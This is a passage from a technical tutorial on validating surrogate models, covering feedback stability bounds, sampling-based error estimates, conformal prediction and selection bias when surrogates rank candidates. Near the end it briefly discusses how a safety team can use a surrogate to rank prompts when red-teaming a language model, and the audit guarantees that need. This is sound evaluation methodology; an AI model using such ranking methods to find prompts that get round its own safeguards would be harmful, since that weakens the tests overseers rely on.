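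The lagged system is the first system with two added lags of 0.025 seconds each. Without feedback, the response takes several seconds, so the lags are barely visible, and the tutorial notes that noisy measurements would hardly distinguish the two systems. With feedback, the first system corrects itself in about a hundredth of a second, which is faster than the lags, so in the lagged system each correction arrives after the output has changed. The controller overshoots, corrects too late in the other direction and overshoots by more.

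Suppose an engineer uses the first system as a surrogate for the lagged system. Every comparison without feedback would support the surrogate, but the engineer would be wrong to conclude that the controlled system is stable. If the growing system were the target instead, the same comparisons would lead the engineer to reject a surrogate that predicts the controlled behaviour very well.

### The small-gain condition and the gap metric

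A proven error bound can still support a claim about a system under feedback, but the controller has to be part of the calculation. Write the target as the surrogate plus an error system Δ, which turns the control signal into the surrogate's output error. The controller reacts to that output error and changes the control signal. Let g be the largest factor by which the loop of controller and surrogate amplifies an output error into a change in the control signal. The small-gain condition is

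g × ‖Δ‖ < 1

If the condition holds, an error shrinks on every trip round the loop, so the controller also stabilises the real target. This also requires that the controller stabilises the surrogate and that Δ is stable. Balanced truncation guarantees a stable Δ, because both the full system and the reduced model are stable.

For the two-state model with an error bound of 0.25, the condition requires g to be below 4. A controller with a g of 3 passes, since 3 × 0.25 is 0.75. A controller with a g of 5 gives 1.25, so it fails the condition but may still be stable. Passing establishes only stability. With a product of 0.75, the control signal in the real system can be up to four times as large as the surrogate predicts (1/(1 − 0.75) = 4), so a claim about peak sway would need a further calculation.

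The condition gives sensible results for the first system and its lagged version. The H-infinity norm of the difference between them is 4.84, which looks small beside a response of 100. Under unit feedback, the controller passes on fast changes at full strength, so g is 1 and the product is 4.84, which fails the test. If the controller reacts a fifth as strongly, g falls to 0.2 and the product to 0.97, so the lagged system must be stable. JuliaControl reports that its response at that setting is reasonably well damped.

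The small-gain condition is cautious, however, and guarantees stability only up to about 0.21 of full feedback strength. A direct calculation shows that the lagged system stays stable up to about 0.84. The condition is stricter because it uses only the size of the signals and so covers the case where errors always return at the worst moment in the cycle.

It also cannot be used for the growing system, because the H-infinity distance between that system and the first is infinite. The appropriate distance for systems under feedback is the gap metric. JuliaControl uses a version called the ν-gap, which runs from 0 for identical systems to 1. The growing system is 0.02 from the first system and the lagged system is 0.89 from it, which is consistent with how they behave once a controller is attached.

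A controller that stabilises the surrogate also stabilises any system whose ν-gap from the surrogate is smaller than the controller's robustness margin, which lies between 0 and 1. For the first system under unit feedback, the standard formula gives a margin of about 0.71. The growing system's ν-gap from the first system is well below this, and the lagged system's is above it.

### How errors grow over time and between connected parts

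Feedback also occurs inside simulations, when a surrogate replaces one part of a larger model. In *Verification and Validation of Physics-Informed Surrogate Component Models for Dynamic Power-System Simulation*, Ellinas, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) studied neural networks that stand in for generators in a power-grid simulator. The surrogate predicts the generator's current, which the simulator uses to calculate the grid's voltages. Those voltages then affect the generator. An error in the current therefore spreads to parts of the simulation that the surrogate didn't replace, and returns to the surrogate as an altered input.

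They derive a limit on how large the error in the surrogate's output can be if the whole simulation is to stay within a chosen tolerance for T seconds:

permitted error = tolerance / (K × [1 + (1 + J) × L × Φ]), with Φ = (eʳᵀ − 1)/r

The letter e is here the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and the other symbols are:

- K, how strongly the voltages react to an error in the current;
- J, how strongly the voltages react to an error in the generator's state, such as its rotor angle;
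- L, how strongly an error in the voltages disturbs the generator's state;
- r, the rate at which an existing error in the state grows, or shrinks if r is negative.

The factor Φ describes how error accumulates. If K and L are 1, J is 0 and r is 1 per second, the permitted error is 37% of the tolerance for a one-second simulation and 0.7% for a five-second one. If r is −1 instead, old errors fade as new ones arrive, and the permitted error never falls below half the tolerance, however long the simulation runs. A surrogate validated over a fifth of a second, the length of the runs used to train these networks, may therefore be useless for a ten-second disturbance in one grid and adequate in another.

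Ellinas and colleagues isolated the effect of K in an experiment with a single generator. They added an artificial error of about 0.02 to the current, so that the faults of a particular neural network would not affect the result. They then compared a strong grid with a weak one, in which the power line has more reactance and the voltage reacts more to changes in current. The largest deviation in the simulation was 0.0078 in the strong grid and 0.0180 in the weak one. The same component error thus caused a deviation 2.3 times as large in the weak grid, so whether a component is good enough cannot be judged from its accuracy alone.

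According to the study, a network's residual is also a convenient but unreliable substitute for its error. Physics-informed networks are trained partly to satisfy the generator's equations, and the residual measures how far they are from doing so at each instant. It came in short bursts around rapid changes, while the error in the predicted state built up over time and could become visible even when the residual was never large for long. One current was especially inaccurate because the simulator calculates it by rotating other quantities through the rotor angle, which can turn a small error in the angle into a larger error in the current.

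The formula proves something about a real simulation only if someone also proves that the surrogate's error stays below the permitted value. Ellinas and colleagues searched for the worst errors using 100 simulated trajectories per model and found the largest near the edges of the operating range. They describe these as the worst cases found, not guaranteed maximums. Errors can compound similarly in a replacement model of a language model, because each layer's input includes the previous layers' errors.

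### When a proof of convergence transfers

Error grows only mildly when r is negative, so it helps to prove that nearby trajectories of the target converge. Engineers can prove this with a certificate, a function that lets them establish a property without simulating every possible run. For convergence, one such certificate is a contraction metric, a way of measuring distance that can vary from place to place, with an inequality stating that the distance between neighbouring states shrinks everywhere in a region.

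Preciado (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, proves when such a certificate carries over from a surrogate to the true system. Let η be the slack, the amount by which the inequality is known to hold with room to spare. The certificate transfers if

η > μδ₀ + 2bδ₁

where δ₀ is the largest error in the surrogate's rates of change, δ₁ is the steepest slope of that error from one state to the next, μ measures how quickly the metric varies, and b is an upper limit on the metric itself.

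The error's slope matters because convergence depends on how the distance between two neighbouring states changes. An error affects that distance only if it differs between the two states, in which case it can drive them apart. For example, the error 0.001 × sin(1000x) never exceeds 0.001, but its slope reaches 1. A surrogate with that error would look almost perfect in an accuracy test but could still be wrong about whether trajectories converge.

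In Preciado's worked example, a system with two states, the slack is 0.0386, μ is at most 1.87 and b is at most 5.94. Preciado then adds an error of adjustable strength δ, for which δ₀ is 1.42δ and δ₁ is 1.23δ. The right-hand side is about 17.3δ, so the certificate transfers as long as δ is below 0.00224. The slope term accounts for 14.6δ of the 17.3δ, or about 85%. This is a problem for surrogates learned from data, because a small fitting error at sampled points does not limit the slope between them. The bound is also conservative, since the inequality still held at every point tested when δ was four times the guaranteed limit.

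### Safety filters that work on a compressed description

A surrogate can have a flaw that cannot be detected by any measure of its prediction error. A safety filter is a program that overrides a controller's commands when the system gets too close to danger. When a hazard is hard to express as an equation, such as spilling a container's contents, engineers train an encoder, which compresses a robot's observations into a short list of numbers. A latent safety filter uses these numbers and a learned model of how they change, which together act as a surrogate for the physical system.

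Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, ask when safety in the compressed description implies safety in the real world. Let h measure true safety, so that the system is safe when h is zero or more. The filter cannot see h and uses a barrier φ instead, a function of the compressed description. According to the learned model, the filter never lets φ fall faster than αφ, so φ has to fall more and more slowly as it approaches zero. The learned model is slightly wrong, however. If it misjudges the motion of the compressed description by up to γ, and φ changes by at most L per unit of that description, then in reality

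rate of change of φ ≥ −αφ − Lγ

When φ reaches −Lγ/α, the right-hand side is zero, so φ can't fall below that value. With L = 2, a model error γ of 0.05 and a rate α of 0.5, the lowest value is −(2 × 0.05)/0.5, or −0.2. The model error therefore requires a safety margin of 0.2.

The encoder adds a second cost, because it discards information and can give several physical states the same description. Mootz and colleagues choose a reference state for each description and define the fibre defect D as the largest amount by which true safety can fall below its value at that reference state. If φ never overstates the safety of the reference states, and starts no lower than −Lγ/α, then at all times

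h ≥ −(Lγ/α + D)

Since the right-hand side is negative, this does not yet guarantee safety. The designer has to build the margin into the filter by enforcing φ − (Lγ/α + D) in place of φ. With the numbers above and D = 0.1, the filter has to treat φ = 0.3 as the boundary. Model error can still push φ 0.2 below that level, to 0.1, and the fibre defect can take up the remaining 0.1, so h stays at or above zero. The designer also has to recheck that the learned model can respect the stricter barrier, because a controller that can stop in time at the old boundary may not be able to at the new one.

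A margin cannot separate two states that the encoder maps to the same point. If one is safe and the other is not, the filter receives the same input for both, so it must accept both or reject both. Increasing the margin can only make it reject both. The filter is still usable if some other points represent only safe states, but if every point represents at least one unsafe state, a sound filter must reject everything.

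The paper demonstrates this with a cart that balances a pole on a track extending 2 metres each side of its centre. Safety means keeping the cart on the track, but the encoder keeps only the pole's angle and its rate of change. Mootz and colleagues compared two runs with the pole tilted by the same amount. One cart started at rest in the centre, and the other started 1.5 metres to one side, moving at half a metre per second. The compressed descriptions and the controller's commands were identical throughout, but the first cart left one end of the track after 9 seconds and the second left the opposite end after 1.8 seconds. The pole's motion doesn't depend on where the cart is, so a model of the compressed description can be exactly right and still miss both failures. No alarm that uses only those descriptions and commands could distinguish the runs.

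Discarding information is not always this serious. If safety doesn't depend on the missing quantity, D is zero. If the missing quantity settles down by itself, D is finite and a margin can cover it. For linear systems, Mootz and colleagues show that, apart from some borderline cases, a finite margin exists unless safety depends on a hidden motion that grows, in which case no certificate exists.

They also trained 30 pairs of encoders for the cart. One encoder in each pair had an extra training goal that rewarded descriptions from which a simple formula could recover the cart's position. The table compares the estimates for the two groups, leaving out one plain encoder whose cart ran off the track.

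| | Plain encoders | Encoders with the extra goal |
|---|---|---|
| Mean model error γ | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Median estimate of the fibre defect D | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Encoders with a usable safety bound | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

The encoders that supported a safety argument had, if anything, larger model error, so anyone choosing between the groups by prediction accuracy would probably have picked the wrong one. These figures come from samples, so they do not certify any encoder. All 59 encoders in the table kept the cart on the track in testing, so the groups differ in what someone could hope to prove about them. The barrier can be misleading. With the excluded encoder, the cart reached the edge of the track while φ was still 0.26.

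### Certificates for systems with chance

Engineers often model systems that move partly at random as Markov decision processes (MDPs), which list a system's possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads to each next state. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) studies how to prove that a fixed policy reaches a target state with probability 1 when these probabilities are learned from samples. An example is proving that a robot always gets back to its charger.

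Their certificate gives every state a score of zero or more that falls by at least ε′ on average with each step until the robot arrives. Let B be the highest score and η the total error in the learned probabilities, added up over all states, actions and outcomes. A wrong probability can change the expected score after a step by at most Bη, so the certificate is also valid for the real system if

η < ε′/B

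If the score is the expected number of steps to the charger, ε′ is 1. In a test system with a highest score of 20 and a total error of 0.02, Bη is 0.4 and the certificate transfers. In another system, the probability of progress is only 0.01 per step and the highest score is 200, so a total error of 0.0167 makes Bη about 3.3, far above the limit. The certificate was still valid for the real system in all seven test systems, including this one, although three of them failed the condition.

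The more serious obstacle is proving that η is small enough. Suppose the robot can leave a certain room only through a door that opens once in a million attempts. Until a sample includes the door opening, the data look the same as they would for a room with no exit, for which no valid certificate exists. Akshay and colleagues prove that no number of samples fixed in advance from the model's size and the desired confidence is always enough. A guarantee becomes possible if someone knows, from a source other than the samples, a minimum probability for every transition that can happen.

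## Estimate the error by sampling when no bound can be proved

Most surrogates have no proven error bound, but their error can be estimated by running the surrogate and the target on the same random sample of cases and comparing the answers. This comparison estimates how often the error exceeds a tolerance, with some chance that the sample is misleading. It can therefore support claims about averages and failure rates, but not a claim about every case.

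### Sample sizes behind "no failures seen"

Suppose an engineer runs the reduced-order and full models of the hospital on n random earthquakes and never finds an error above 15 millimetres. Let p be the true share of earthquakes with a larger error. One random earthquake avoids that share with probability 1 − p, and n independent ones all avoid it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the number of runs at which a clean result would be a 1-in-20 fluke:

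n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Error rate to rule out, p | Clean runs needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 (about 3,000) |
| One in a million | About 3 million |

For small p, n is close to 3/p. The 95% means that if the true error rate were p or higher, at most 1 in 20 samples of size n would contain no errors. It is not the probability that the rate is below p.

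The first row is a standard rule in nuclear safety analysis. Engineers simulate an accident 59 times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random each time, and take the highest result, such as the peak fuel temperature. With 95% confidence, at least 95% of possible results lie below that value. The rule comes from a formula by the statistician Samuel Wilks, which the German nuclear safety institute GRS introduced to the field in the early 1990s, according to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017). *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools* attributes the rule's popularity to its simplicity and its fit with existing regulation.

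The rule leaves up to 5% of results above the limit, and *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* points out that these may exceed what the plant can withstand. The limit also varies from sample to sample. Pál and Makai object in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis* that repeating the search can easily give a higher one. For two independent sets of 59 runs, the chance that the second has the higher maximum is one half. Usually, though, the limit is higher than necessary. In a test in Hallee and Metzroth's *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (2017), it was 2.313, while the true 95th percentile was 1.645. More runs reduce the variation. For example, the second-highest of 93 results gives the same guarantee as the highest of 59 but varies less.

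A team that finds a failure can't discard the sample and draw another 59. If the true failure rate is 5%, each fresh sample has a 4.8% chance of being clean, so a team that kept trying would have a better than even chance of getting one within 15 attempts.

The surrogate also saves no computation if the engineer has only one question of this kind. If the 59 runs of the full model never show a sway above 100 millimetres, those runs alone support the claim that the building exceeds 100 millimetres in fewer than 5% of earthquakes. The surrogate becomes useful when one set of comparisons supports many later predictions. Even 59 runs can be too many. Dallara's airflow simulations take tens of thousands of core-hours each, so 59 of them would take more than half a million core-hours.

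Samples that include failures need a different formula. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*, trained a neural network to imitate a controller that solves an optimisation problem before each command. The network cut the average computing time per step from 2.06 milliseconds to 0.028. Their stability proof requires the network's commands to stay within 0.00026 of the optimiser's. Runs from 90.95% of 100,000 random starting states met this condition, which gave a guaranteed rate of 90.5% with 99.999% confidence. With 1,000 states, the guaranteed rate fell to 84.2%.

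They then ran the network from 500,000 random states. Every run settled at the desired point without breaking a constraint. The zero-failure formula puts the violation rate below about 6 in a million with 95% confidence, so most of the runs that missed the error tolerance were harmless. For this claim, counting failures of the controlled system gave a much stronger result than counting excessive errors.

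All these figures depend on the test cases being independent and representative of the cases that will arise in practice. Fifty-nine aftershocks of one earthquake, for example, are not independent tests. Yu and colleagues sampled starting states uniformly from the whole permitted region, so a machine that spent most of its time in one part of that region could fail far more often. Testing a language model on 3,000 ordinary customer requests provides little evidence about how it will respond to a user who is trying to make it misbehave, and no sample size makes up for conditions that the sample left out.

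### Conformal prediction

The zero-failure count starts from a tolerance and estimates how often the error exceeds it. Conformal prediction starts from the rate and finds the tolerance. It puts an interval around each surrogate output, without assuming anything about the shape of the error distribution. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, describe the procedure. For a 90% interval from 100 cases, it goes as follows:

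1. Set aside 100 cases that played no part in fitting the surrogate. These are the calibration set.
2. Run the target on each and record the size of the surrogate's error.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the 91st. The rank is 0.9 × (100 + 1), rounded up.
4. For each new input, report the surrogate's answer plus or minus that error.

If the 91st smallest of the 100 errors is 6 millimetres, a predicted sway of 80 millimetres becomes an interval from 74 to 86. A new error has a 91/101, or 90.1%, probability of being no larger than the 91st, because it is equally likely to take any of the 101 places when ranked with the old ones.

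The same idea can be applied to a whole simulated path. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) describes a method that trains a surrogate on sampled trajectories and computes the set of all states the surrogate can reach. The method then enlarges this set by an error term so that the real system stays inside it with at least a chosen probability.

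Statisticians call the share of cases in which the interval contains the true answer its coverage. We call it the hit rate here to avoid confusion with the coverage of a surrogate, which is unrelated. The 90% hit rate is an average over inputs. If nine earthquakes in ten are moderate and the interval is right for 98% of those, it could be right for only 18% of the severe ones and still average 90%. Calibrating separately for each kind of earthquake can remedy this, but it leaves fewer cases for each.

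Small calibration sets are a problem because the 90% is also an average over the calibration sets that could have been drawn, and an engineer has only one. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues show that with 100 calibration cases and a 90% target, about 46% of sets produce intervals with a true hit rate below 90%, and about 10% of sets produce a rate below 86%.

A different guarantee is that, with a chosen confidence, this particular set of intervals has at least a chosen minimum hit rate. If the interval uses the m-th smallest of n errors, its hit rate follows a Beta(m, n − m + 1) distribution, so the engineer can look up the smallest m that meets the guarantee. For 100 cases, a minimum hit rate of 90% and 95% confidence, m is 96 instead of 91, which makes the interval wider. With a large calibration set, the two methods give almost the same result.

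The 59-run rule is the special case in which the interval uses the largest error in the set. With that interval, 59 cases are enough to give 95% confidence that the hit rate is at least 95%.

### Surrogates that err on the safe side

For many safety claims, only one direction of error is dangerous. An aircraft's overrun warning system needs to know the plane's stopping distance, but the manufacturer's reference model is too demanding for the onboard computer, so a neural network can replace it. If the network predicts too short a distance, the plane may run off the runway. Predicting too long a distance may only make the crew abandon a landing that would have been safe. *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates* (Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta, 2020) therefore defines a safe surrogate as one that overestimates the reference model's output with high probability.

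*Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022) reports how the method worked at Airbus. A network trained in the usual way was accurate but predicted too short a braking distance in 55% of test cases. The team found the network's largest underestimate in 181,000 calibration cases and added that amount to every prediction.

| | Ordinary network | Shifted networks |
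|---|---|---|
| Underestimates in the test set | 55% | At most 0.001% |
| Guaranteed limit on underestimates | None useful | 0.04% |
| Mean squared error | 5.3 | 94 to 142 |

The guarantee has a one-in-a-billion chance of being based on a misleading calibration set. It also made the estimates less accurate, as the typical error, which is the square root of the last row, became four to five times as large. The lowest figure, 94, came from a network whose training had already taken the later shift into account. The loss of accuracy was even larger in a separate comparison, where a network proven never to underestimate had a typical error of 445.7, compared with 3.3 for an ordinary one.

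The 0.04% also depends on which landings are included. Ducoffe notes that certification authorities want the tested range to be wider than the range of real operations. A wider range can make the measured failure rate lower than the real one, even though it seems cautious. If real landings occupy a tenth of the tested range and all the underestimates fall within that tenth, the real rate is 0.4%. This rate does not include the reference model's own error.

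### Near-perfect accuracy and the worst possible choice

So far, we have assumed that the cases to be predicted arrive at random. But engineers also use surrogates to choose cases, for example by ranking a million designs and building the best one. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) shows that choosing this way changes the statistics. It cites a project that screened millions of candidate crystals by their predicted stability. An automated laboratory guided by the rankings reported dozens of new compounds, but independent researchers concluded that most of them were misidentified or already known.

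Their first theorem shows that even a near-perfect R² gives no protection. Take a million designs, half with a true value of 1 and half with a true value of 0. The surrogate is exactly right about all of them except one worthless design, which it rates at 1.1. Its R² is

1 − 4 × 1.1² / 1,000,000 = 0.999995

But the engineer builds the worthless design because it has the highest rating. A surrogate with a very low R² can also lead to the right choice. If two designs are worth 0 and 1 and the surrogate rates them 0 and 3, its R² is −7, but the better design still gets the higher rating.

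When a surrogate is used to choose among candidates, the choice depends only on how it ranks them. Ma and Zhao prove that the top-rated candidate is within ε of the best in every possible set if and only if the surrogate never reverses the order of two candidates whose true values differ by more than ε. The average error over all candidates hides rare failures and is a poor guide to the error on the top-rated candidate.

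### The best of a million candidates

Choosing the top-ranked option also selects for error. Suppose a million damper designs would all hold the hospital's sway to 100 millimetres, and the surrogate's errors are independent and normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation σ of 2 millimetres. The engineer picks the design with the lowest predicted sway. Because the designs are equally good, this is the one whose sway the surrogate underestimates most.

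For N candidates, Ma and Zhao prove that the expected over-optimism is at most 2σ√(ln N), and that in a case like this one it is at least

(1 − 1/e) × σ × z

where e is the mathematical constant and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 1/N. For a million candidates, √(ln N) is 3.72 and z is 4.75, so the limits are 7.4σ and 3.0σ. The actual average is about 4.9σ, or nearly 10 millimetres. The engineer expects a sway of about 90 and gets 100, although the surrogate has no bias at all. A thousand candidates would already give 3.2σ, so most of the damage comes early.

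When designs differ greatly in quality, the effect can be much smaller, because a truly good design is more likely to be chosen. How much smaller depends on where the surrogate's errors occur, which a random test doesn't measure.

### Audit the winners

If a share p of candidates is badly overrated, the probability that the winner among N random candidates is one of them can be as high as

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

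If the surrogate badly overrates none of 3,000 randomly chosen test candidates, we can be 95% confident that p, the probability of such an error on a random candidate, is below 0.1%. But if p is just under 0.1% and the engineer picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates, the chance that the winner is badly overrated could be as high as 63%, because picking the highest score favors overrated candidates.

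To guarantee a failure rate below 1% when choosing from 100 candidates, a random audit has to show that p is below about 0.01%, which takes some 30,000 clean tests. Ma and Zhao's alternative imitates the search instead:

1. Draw a set of candidates in the same way as the real search will.
2. Rank them with the surrogate.
3. Measure only the winner on the target system, and record whether the surrogate badly overrated it.
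4. Repeat with fresh sets.

About 300 clean rounds are enough, because each round is a direct test of the event that matters.

Another version of the audit sets a floor for the true values of future winners, the candidates that the surrogate rates best. Ma and Zhao measured 120 winners, each the best-rated of 100 candidates, and took the 12th-lowest result as the floor. With 95% confidence, at most 20% of later winners fall below it. This holds however poor the surrogate is, because a poor surrogate only lowers the floor.

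### Results over 432 surrogates

Ma and Zhao tested their theory on three tasks for which they knew the true value of every candidate: 1,152 settings for a machine-learning method called gradient boosting, 576 settings for a support-vector classifier, and 15,625 neural-network designs from a public benchmark. They trained 432 surrogates of six types, half on representative candidates and the rest on only the worse half of the candidates, as happens when nobody has yet built a good design.

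For each surrogate, they measured how much value an engineer would lose by trusting its choice among 100 candidates. They compared how well this loss is tracked by R² and by an audit statistic, which is how often one fresh random candidate beats the winner of a separate set by more than a tolerance. The table gives the strength of each measure's rank correlation with the loss, where 1 means the measure orders the surrogates perfectly.

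| Task and training data | Winner audit, many rounds | Winner audit, 120 rounds | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting, representative | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Gradient boosting, worse half | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Support-vector classifier, representative | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Support-vector classifier, worse half | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Network designs, representative | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
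| Network designs, worse half | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

The results in the first column are less impressive than they look because, as Ma and Zhao acknowledge, an audit with enough rounds simulates the thing it predicts. The 120-round column is the fairer comparison, and there the audit still does better than R² in every row. R² was a reasonable guide for gradient boosting but a poor one for network designs, and an engineer with only the R² could not have known whether it was a reliable guide.

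Individual surrogates differed even more. Two linear surrogates made by the same procedure overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of random candidates. But when the winner was chosen from 1,000 candidates, one surrogate never overrated it and the other always did.

Conservative surrogates need the same test. Of those that Ma and Zhao deliberately trained to predict low, one stayed conservative on the classifier task, but another trained by the same procedure failed to do so in 30% of searches. Conformal prediction also failed under selection. With 120 measurements and a permitted failure rate of 20%, its lower limits failed for 12% to 23% of random candidates, roughly as intended, but for up to 99% of winners. The winner audit's floor, computed from the same number of measurements, failed at most 15% of the time.

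### Surrogate outputs are not measurements

Search programs often add a surrogate's predictions to the data as if they were real results. This is harmless when the data are used only to choose what to try next, but not when they are used to judge whether the surrogate is good enough.

Ma and Zhao give a minimal example with two designs, one worthless and one good, which the surrogate ranks in the wrong order. In each round, a program records the surrogate's prediction for each design as another measurement. Repeated predictions for the same design always agree, so the program's confidence intervals shrink until they no longer overlap. The program then certifies the worthless design with probability 1, without any real tests.

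The same problem arises with the 59-run rule. If 50 of the 59 clean runs are surrogate outputs, the engineer has only nine real ones. Those nine rule out failure rates above 28%, whereas 59 real runs would rule out rates above 5%.

Ma and Zhao allow predictions to be used freely for proposing candidates and training models, but require every certified conclusion to rest on real measurements. They prove that under this rule a bad surrogate can waste measurements but cannot make the certificate less reliable than stated. In their gradient-boosting task, good proposals cut the number of measurements needed to reach a target quality from 204 to 94. When a biased surrogate was used without checking, it predicted a score of 0.43 for the candidate it selected, but the real score was 0.34. The rule still allows methods such as conformal prediction, which calibrate surrogate outputs against real results,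 but for selected candidates the calibration must account for the selection.

### When an audit expires

An audit is valid only for the fitted surrogate it tested and the way the candidates were generated. It no longer applies after retraining, because two surrogates from the same procedure can behave as differently as the linear pair did. A change in the candidates can also invalidate it. Let β be the largest difference in the probability of any event between the old and new candidate distributions. The failure rate for a choice among N candidates can then rise by as much as Nβ. If N is 100 and β is 0.03, Nβ is 3, so the audit no longer guarantees any limit on the failure rate below 1.

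Measured failures rose much more slowly. Ma and Zhao mixed weak network designs into the candidates and kept using floors from the old audits, which allowed a failure rate of up to 20%. No surrogate exceeded that rate until β reached about 0.2, and the worst failure rate at a β of 0.39 was 27%. Engineers can rarely measure β in practice, so Ma and Zhao recommend treating the old audit as invalid after any such change. A new audit took another 120 measurements and restored the guarantee in all 48 cases.

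### Searching for safe designs and for dangerous inputs

Anyone who uses a surrogate to find a safe design should therefore expect the chosen design to be worse than predicted, and should test it on the target system. For a single design, this test is simpler than an audit. Ma and Zhao prove that checking one of the surrogate's comparisons takes about as many real measurements as making the comparison directly. An audit saves measurements when it covers many choices. In their network-design task, finding 100 designs in the top 1% took one-fourteenth as many measurements as random search, including those used to train and audit the surrogate. If the task is to certify the best item on a fixed list of unrelated candidates, the surrogate saves no measurements, because every item must be measured.

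Testing the chosen dampers may require a sample of earthquakes. One run of the full model shows how they perform in only one earthquake, so a claim about 95% of earthquakes still needs 59 runs.

Suppose a safety team searches for dangerous inputs by ranking prompts with a surrogate and testing the top ones on the real language model. The team can miss dangerous prompts that the surrogate wrongly rates as harmless, because they are never tested. Overrated prompts only waste time, because the test exposes them. To rule out serious misses, the team needs a stronger guarantee, that the surrogate's top-ranked prompt is nearly as dangerous as the worst one in the set. For sets of 100 prompts and a failure rate of 10%, Ma and Zhao's audit needs about 3,000 rounds of two measurements each to give this guarantee, compared with 29 rounds to show that top-ranked prompts are rarely overrated. Ma and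 Zhao prove that no other audit design can do fundamentally better. The guarantee applies only to sets of prompts drawn as in the audit, so it doesn't cover an attacker who invents new prompts after seeing the defences.

The theorems' formulas with N also assume independent random candidates. Many search programs instead use the surrogate's output to improve one candidate step by step, so auditing them would mean repeating the whole search for each sample. Even a good surrogate may not qualify for the stronger guarantee. On a test problem with several nearly equal peaks, Ma and Zhao's statistic could not certify a failure rate below about 73%, even for perfect predictions, whose true failure rate is zero. All three experiments tuned machine-learning models, where a bad choice lowers accuracy but does not endanger lives.

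Finally, the guarantees cover single choices, including picking the best of several finished control programs if someone scores each one on complete real trials. They don't cover a program that improves itself step by step with a surrogate's help, because an error accepted at one step changes every later step. Ma and Zhao list that case as an open problem.

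## Check the surrogate outside the data it was fitted to

Test results from a random sample do not cover kinds of input missing from the sample, so those inputs need a separate check.

### Interpolation, extrapolation and range checks

A surrogate interpolates when it predicts a case within the range of the cases it was fitted to, and extrapolates when the case is outside that range. If engineers fit a linear surrogate of the hospital to earthquakes with peak ground accelerations between 0.1 and 0.4 times gravity, it interpolates at 0.25 and extrapolates at 0.6. At 0.6 the surrogate continues the same straight line, but the real building's columns may crack and start to behave differently.

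The simplest safeguard is a range check, which accepts a case if every input lies between its lowest and highest values in the fitting data. This works for one input but not for several. If the fitting data contain strong, short earthquakes and weak, long ones, an earthquake that is both strong and long passes both range checks, although the data contain nothing like it.

The problem grows quickly with the number of inputs. If each of ten inputs can be low, medium or high, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. A thousand fitting runs cover at most 1.7% of these, but all 59,049 would pass a range check.

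*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) deliberately creates such a gap. Its training data pair a first hidden factor with a second, and the second with a third, but never the first with the third. Linear probes failed on the missing pair when there were more factors than activation dimensions. Different combinations of factors can then produce the same activations but require different labels, so no linear rule gets them all right.

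A stricter definition counts a case as interpolation only if it is a weighted average of fitting cases. With thousands of dimensions, as in a language model's activations, almost every new case fails this test, even if it comes from the same source as the fitting data. So in practice, people ask how far a case is from the fitting data.

### Distance to the fitting data

A useful measure of distance from the fitting data accounts for how the inputs vary together. The Mahalanobis distance does this by measuring how far a case is from the average, relative to the spread of the data in that direction. Suppose strength and duration have a correlation of −0.9 in the fitting data. An earthquake two standard deviations above average in strength and two below in duration has a distance of 2.1. An earthquake two standard deviations above average in both has a distance of 8.9, although a range check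 would treat the two alike.

Activations have an obvious distance of this kind, although text does not. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, measured it for transcoders and sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder resembles a transcoder but learns to reproduce its input activations. Both build their output from a fixed set of directions, one per feature, and new kinds of text can make the network rely on other directions.

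Let Δ be the distance between the surrogate's main directions and the network's main directions on the new text. Lim and colleagues prove that

(γ/2) × Δ² ≤ extra loss ≤ (β/2) × Δ²

The extra loss is how much more of the activations the surrogate's main directions miss than the best set of the same number of directions would. The numbers γ and β depend on how unevenly the new activations are spread across directions. Estimating Δ takes only a sample of unlabelled text.

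But a small Δ is not enough. Lim and colleagues tested a transcoder for GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on prompts designed to provoke false statements. They removed the 32 most important features and scored the transcoder higher the more the model's answer weakened.

| Transcoder | Δ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 7.63 | 0.74 |
| Directions rotated to match the new text | 0 | 0.44 |
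| Directions rotated, then refitted | 1.59 | 0.96 |

Rotation alone removed the distance but made the score worse. Training on new data did not guarantee an improvement either. When the unchanged transcoder replaced the original layer's output, the model's prediction error changed by 0.047. A transcoder trained from scratch on the new kind of text changed it by 0.276, and the rotated and refitted one changed it by 0.0014.

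An autoencoder's reconstruction error can also serve as a warning, because it can be computed without labels. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) uses it to decide when to stop steering an image model with an autoencoder's features. The error is measured relative to the variation in the activations, so a value above 1 means the autoencoder does worse than always guessing the average.

### Held-out regions instead of held-out points

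Engineers often test a surrogate on randomly chosen cases left out of the fitting. Most of these cases have close neighbours in the fitting data, so they mainly test interpolation. To test extrapolation, engineers can withhold a whole range or category of cases, such as every earthquake above 0.3 times gravity or every estate car. They then fit the surrogate to the rest and test it on the withheld cases.

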